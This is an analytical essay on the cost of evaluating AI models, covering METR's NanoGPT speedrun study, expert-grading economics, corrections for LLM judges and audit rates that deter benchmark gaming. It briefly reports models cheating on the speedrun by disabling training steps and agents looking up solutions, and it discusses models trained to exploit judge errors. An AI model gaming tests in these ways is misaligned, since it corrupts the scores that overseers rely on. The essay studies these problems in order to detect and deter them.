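The $2,500 comes from METR's first application of the method, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps since May 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, which METR priced at $150 an hour. The volunteers had already done the work for their own reasons, so METR got a long human baseline and had to pay only for reconstructing how much effort it took.

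METR then let six models try to improve an already fast version, spending up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Some models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it ended.

The human price is the weakest part of the calculation. A 33-fold speed-up amounts to about 350 successive improvements of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. Yet METR puts the total human effort at about $250,000. Perhaps the early improvements were much cheaper, but METR calls the figure very uncertain. The uncertainty matters because doubling the human price in the invented example more than doubles the agent's horizon. The results also exclude models released since Opus 4.8.

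The agents worked alone, whereas researchers normally use AI as a tool. METR used to measure the effect of AI as a tool with trials in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this method became unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many also now run several agents at once, so it is hard to tell how long any one task took. Costly trials can therefore become unreliable too, in this case because people had come to value AI so much.

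METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This shows how much better the newer model is for the task, but not how much either one helps compared with no AI.

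### When the program's run costs more than its grade

Other automated tests of agents besides PaperBench are also expensive to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers that compares agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. That is $1.84 per run, 18 times the ten cents assumed at the start. Making six attempts at everything, as METR does, would cost about $240,000. Individual runs can cost far more than the average; the limit for NanoGPT is $10,000.

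Ben Cottier of Epoch AI argues that a new capability is expensive to measure but soon becomes cheap to use. The first system that can do a task may need a great deal of computing, which evaluators have to pay for if they want to know the best that AI can do. Later models do the same work with less computing. First Proof's mathematics tests fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra alone solved more problems in October than ProofCouncil had in June, at about a ninetieth of the cost, although the comparison is rough because the problems were different.

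If Cottier is right, a business choosing a model can save money by waiting a few months before testing it. But an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities can't wait, because they need to find them before many people can afford to use them. Waiting also doesn't reduce the cost of human baselines.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

A test can become too easy for AI systems before its makers have got much use from it. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In July, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

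That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Zvi Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The standard score is better for comparing models, while the adapted score better shows what a determined developer can get from its own model. The standard version can still separate the two models, but scores on the test rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, so it probably won't do so for much longer.

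### Who can pay for the next test?

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this problem will get worse. In its model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, as with METR's tasks. It assumes that the cost of writing such questions rises ever more steeply with difficulty, because few experts can write them.

The paper also argues that private companies will spend too little on good tests. Suppose a new benchmark would cost $300,000 and be worth a total of $1 million to the people who rely on it, but its maker could earn only $100,000 from it. The maker would lose $200,000, so it wouldn't build the benchmark. A large developer may pay anyway for its own purposes, as OpenAI did for GDPval's thousands of expert hours, but it then controls the test. The paper therefore proposes public funding for independent evaluation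 institutes comparable to NIST.

Its evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

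These figures suggest a modest shortage of experts at most. People have little reason to take extra work that pays less than their job, so the average premium would probably be positive even if experts were plentiful. Some of the premium may also compensate for irregular work. The difficulty score combines micro1's rating of the task with completion time and how much the quality of the work varied, so it doesn't show which tasks are hard for AI. Comparing the hardest and easiest quarters of tasks also doesn't show that costs rise ever more steeply as tasks get harder.

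Even if the wage data are right, task length affects the cost of timing a task much more than wages do. A 28% rise in pay raises that cost by 28%, while moving from eight-hour to 32-hour tasks quadruples it. The scarcity argument is stronger for question writers, but the paper has no separate data on them.

The paper is not independent of micro1, which supplied the data. The paper's page on micro1's website lists Mark Esposito as the company's chief economist, a connection that the working paper doesn't disclose. The wage figures come from an unpublished manuscript whose authors also include Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will go on needing structured human work, which is what micro1 sells. The figures may still be right, but outsiders need the underlying data to check them.

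By contrast, *LLM Automation Displaces RLHF Specialists*, investor research from Sacra, warns that the market for experts may shrink as models produce more training data and evaluate their own work, leaving people only the hardest cases. Both forecasts could be right if developers hire fewer experts and pay the remaining ones more.

The companies that supply these experts sell services for both training and evaluating AI models. micro1 offers AI laboratories "frontier evaluations and RL environments", the latter being tasks for training models by reward. Sacra describes micro1's business as supplying specialists for both training and evaluation. Scale AI, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, also works on both.

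Using the same lawyers or programmers to write private benchmarks and training tasks can weaken the benchmarks, although it makes commercial sense. An expert who writes both may use the same kinds of problem and the same idea of a good answer. A model trained on those tasks could then do unusually well on the benchmark without having seen any of its questions. The supplier also profits when a test no longer distinguishes between models, since it can sell both the replacement and the training material for it. There is no evidence here that any of these companies has deliberately exploited this position. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that whoever runs a benchmark be independent of the companies it evaluates, and a supplier whose customers are AI laboratories would have trouble meeting that standard.

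## Dividing a budget between cheap and expert grading

An evaluator who can't afford expert grading for every answer can pay experts to grade a random sample, measure the automated grader's error on that sample, and use it to correct the automated score on the rest. Survey statisticians have long used this technique. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) adapted it for predictions from machine-learning systems, and evaluators can apply it to model judges.

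### Correcting a cheap grader

The corrected score is

(mean cheap grade on *N* answers) + (mean of expert grade minus cheap grade on *n* other answers)

Suppose a model judge passes 80% of 10,000 lease summaries written by one AI model. A lawyer then grades another 200 summaries, picked at random from the same source, and the judge grades those too:

| | Lawyer passes | Lawyer fails |
|---|---|---|
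| Judge passes | 130 | 28 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 34 |

The judge passes 158 of the 200 (79%) and the lawyer passes 138 (69%), so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high. The corrected score is 80 − 10 = 70%.

Its variance is

(variance of the cheap grades)/*N* + (variance of the differences)/*n*

which here is 0.16/10,000 + 0.17/200, or about 0.00087. The standard error is the square root of this, 2.9 points. The lawyer's 200 grades alone would have given 69% with a standard error of 3.3 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades, so a million more verdicts from the judge would hardly reduce it.

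The evaluator can do better by giving the judge less weight:

(expert mean on *n*) + *w* × (judge's mean on *N* − judge's mean on *n*)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to choose the weight from the data so that the result is essentially never worse than using the expert grades alone. In the lease example, the best weight is about 0.62, which lowers the standard error to 2.7 points, as if the lawyer had graded 287 summaries.

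At the earlier assumed price of $100 each, those 87 extra grades would have cost $8,700. The judge's 10,200 verdicts cost about $100 at one cent each, which *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) suggests as an upper figure. Producing 10,000 more summaries at ten cents each adds $1,000, so the correction saves about $7,600. But if each attempt cost $10, as an agent's might, the extra attempts would cost $100,000, and it would be cheaper to pay the lawyer for the extra grades.

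The method depends on three assumptions. The lawyer's sample must be random and come from the same population as the other answers. The evaluator must settle on the judge beforehand, because adjusting the judge's instructions until it agrees with these 200 grades would make the correction too small. The lawyer's grades must also be right, because the correction leaves the lawyer's mistakes in the score.

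### What a judge's accuracy is worth

With the best weight and a very large number of cheap grades, the number of expert grades needed falls by the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the simplest case, half the answers are good and the judge is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad ones. The correlation is then twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Agreement rate | Correlation | Expert grades saved |
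|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 10% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% |

An automated grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time, like OpenAI's for GDPval, would reduce the number of expert grades needed by only about a tenth.

Outside this simple case, the agreement rate is a poor guide to how many expert grades a judge saves, because guessing can produce high agreement, as it could on the Remote Labor Index. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that passes 90% of answers at random agrees with the experts 82% of the time but saves no expert grades. The judge in the lease example also agreed with the lawyer 82% of the time, but it saved about 30% of the expert grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can save no expert grades at any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%. An evaluator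 should therefore report how often the judge passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with experts 95% of the time could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so without correction, its ranking of two models is certain to be correct only if they are more than 10 points apart.

### When the judge is no better than the model

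Developers most need to evaluate their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a correction can then at best halve the number of expert grades needed. The result holds if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. The argument has three steps:

1. If the evaluator picks answers for expert grading at random, no unbiased method beats the weighted correction. The squared correlation is therefore the largest possible saving.
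2. The judge is useful only if it can tell the model's bad answers from its good ones. Under the theorem's condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers to find.
3. With that many mistakes, the squared correlation can't exceed one half, however the mistakes fall.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdict is wrong on ten. The saving depends on which ten:

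| The judge's ten mistakes | Answers it fails | Of these, truly bad | Expert grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on good answers | 20 | 10 | 44% |
| Five on good, five on bad | 10 | 5 | 20% |
| All on bad answers | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge fails are good.

Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on real data, including expert comparisons of chatbot answers. The possible saving was below half, often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B, on multiple-choice questions.

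Without correction, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, so its true score is 85%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95%. The judge gives A 95% because A shares 15 of its mistakes, and gives B 85% because B shares only five.

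The factor-of-2 limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the work. For example, a model summarizing a lease has to find the notice period in thirty pages, while a judge with a lawyer's rubric only has to check the summary for "180 days". If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical limit rises to a factor of 20. This may make rubrics like FrontierCode's worth their high price.

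### How many answers to send to experts

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how to split a fixed budget. If the judge grades every answer and experts grade a random share *p* of them, the best share is

*p* = √((*c*/*C*) × *D*/(*V* − *D*))

where *c* is the cost of a cheap grade, *C* the cost of an expert grade, *D* the average squared difference between the two grades and *V* the variance of the expert grades. For yes-or-no verdicts, *D* is simply the share of cases in which the graders disagree.

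Suppose half the answers are good, so *V* is 0.25, and the judge disagrees with experts 10% of the time. An expert grade costs $100, and a cheap one costs 11 cents, including the model's attempt. The best share of answers to send to experts is 2.7%, or one in 37. A budget of $10,000 then pays for about 3,550 cheap grades and 96 expert ones, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Spending it all on experts would buy 100 grades, with a standard error of 5 points. Reaching 3.3 points with experts alone would cost about $23,000.

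Because of the square root, making the cheap grade a hundred times cheaper reduces the experts' share only tenfold. If *D* is almost as large as *V*, then by the formula the evaluator should not use the judge at all. In this example, *D* gets that large when the judge disagrees with experts nearly a quarter of the time. A judge that disagrees a third of the time is past that point, though a weighted correction could still make it slightly useful.

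An evaluator can save more by sending experts the answers that the judge is most likely to have graded wrongly. In one comparison of two chatbots, this method needed about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision, although the expensive grader was another model, not a person. On ordinary data, choosing the uncertain cases was only slightly better than choosing at random, partly because the judge's uncertainty did not predict its mistakes well.

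*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide questions among several judges that differ in price and reliability. This can make cheap grades more consistent, but it doesn't remove biases that the judges share.

### Choosing informative questions

Evaluators can also save money by asking fewer questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In the version that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, the chance of a right answer is

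*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* how sharply it separates candidates. The information from one question is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has an even chance. If *a* is the same for all questions, one of these is worth about 25 that the model would get right 99% of the time.

The evaluator can choose questions to suit each model during the test, or pick one informative subset for all models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that a fixed subset can be used immediately but is likely to be less accurate for some models. Either way, the savings are largest when attempts are expensive. Using a tenth of the tasks would cut the cost of an $8,000 agent test to about $800.

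None of this stops gaming. The difficulty estimates are based on earlier models' results, so a new model that has memorised the hard questions will look more able than it is. A shorter test also gives each memorised question more weight.

### Why gaming changes the sums

The cheapest plan is to have experts grade one model's answers, use those grades to correct the cheap judge's scores, and reuse the correction for later models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five AI systems on 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 as the expert at 16 times the judge's price. If one judge verdict costs one unit, having GPT-5 grade every answer costs 5 × 16 = 80 units per request. Having the judge grade every answer and GPT-5 grade 5% of one system's answers costs 5 + 0.05 × 16 = 5.8 units, about 14 times less. The cheaper plan still ranked 99% of pairs of systems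 correctly.

The reused correction worked for three of the other four systems but badly overrated the fourth, which the researchers had designed to be unhelpful. They therefore recommend grading a small sample from each new system to check that the old correction still holds. Grading a 5% sample from all five systems would raise the cost to 9 units, about one-ninth the cost of using GPT-5 for everything.

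A reused correction can fail even if nobody is gaming the grading. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on how often a judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. If it passes 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 72% overall, the true score is (72 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 70%. When the judge passes right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, the denominator is close to zero, so a small difference in these rates between models causes a large error.

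*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. Separate corrections for each model gave the right order but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 15 points.

Gaming makes such failures more likely, because training a model against a judge changes the kinds of mistake the judge has to catch. Suppose experts find that a judge passes 80% of an old model's answers when only 70% are good, so its score is 10 points too high. The developer trains the next model against this judge, which then passes 95% of the new model's answers. Subtracting the same 10 points gives 85%. But if the new model has mainly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, experts might pass only 65%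 of its answers, and the apparent gain of 15 points would really be a loss of 5. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against a judge gained on its score but either did worse under a stronger judge or misled that one too.

Experts therefore need to grade a sample of each new model's own answers. At 200 grades per model, a developer testing a new version every week would pay about $1 million a year, a fifth of the $5.2 million it would cost to have experts grade all 1,000 of each version's attempts. Keeping the same experts may be harder than paying them. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that newer models become harder to add as the original experts become unavailable.

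### How often to audit

An evaluator who can't afford a sample from every model can audit some of them at random, as long as developers lose enough when an audit catches them. Suppose a developer gains *G* from gaming that goes undetected and loses *L* if an audit detects it. If the evaluator audits a share *q* of models, and every audit of a gamed model succeeds, the expected gain from gaming is

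(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

This is negative when *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss equals the gain, the evaluator has to audit more than half of all models. If the loss is nine times the gain, auditing more than 10% is enough.

Real audits miss things, so the overall chance of being caught has to exceed the threshold. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a similar condition, with a single probability that an audit happens and finds the problem. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a trick that an expert would recognise. A random check of 50 answers has a 92% chance of including at least one, so with *L* at nine times *G* the evaluator has to audit about 11% of models. At $5,000 per audit, that averages $550 per model. If only 0.3% of answers contain a trick, close to the rate of cheating CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, the same check has a 14% chance of including one,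 and the evaluator would have to audit more than 70% of models.

Raising the penalty for cheating may not reduce cheating if the evaluator decides each time whether to audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties", which is known from research on inspections. A larger penalty makes cheating less attractive, so the evaluator audits less often, and in theory the two effects cancel out. In laboratory experiments, inspectors did check less often when penalties were higher, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. An evaluator can avoid the problem by publicly committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when audits find nothing.

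### What do developers lose when caught?

If an evaluator only takes back what a developer gained by gaming, *L* is zero and no audit rate below 100% will deter anyone. FrontierCode is stricter and gives a score of zero to any run flagged for consulting the solution. Suppose an agent would score 40% on a task honestly and could score 60% by looking up the answer. Looking it up gains the agent 20 points if it goes undetected and loses it 40 if it is caught, so catching a third of such runs would be enough to remove the incentive.

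If a developer releases a different model from the one it entered on Arena, it loses its score only until Arena has tested the released model. Meta also suffered some embarrassment over Llama 4, though it is hard to say how much that harmed the company. If Reiter is right that AI companies' valuations don't fall when academics question their scores, criticism alone adds little to *L*.

MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems run AI models, has more formal rules. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to say so when they compare verified results with unverified ones. Its audit guidelines let an auditor pick tests at random and try to reproduce the results. Speed is easier to check this way than the quality of a legal summary, but a leaderboard could also mark results as verified and withdraw that status from developers caught gaming the leaderboard.

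Suppose a place on the leaderboard is worth at least as much to a developer at each launch as it would gain from gaming the leaderboard once. Excluding the developer from the leaderboard for its next nine launches would then make *L* at least nine times *G*, and an audit rate just above 10% would be enough to deter gaming if audits were reliable. But the evaluator would have to be willing to exclude a major company, which is harder for a business like Arena that sells services to the companies it ranks.
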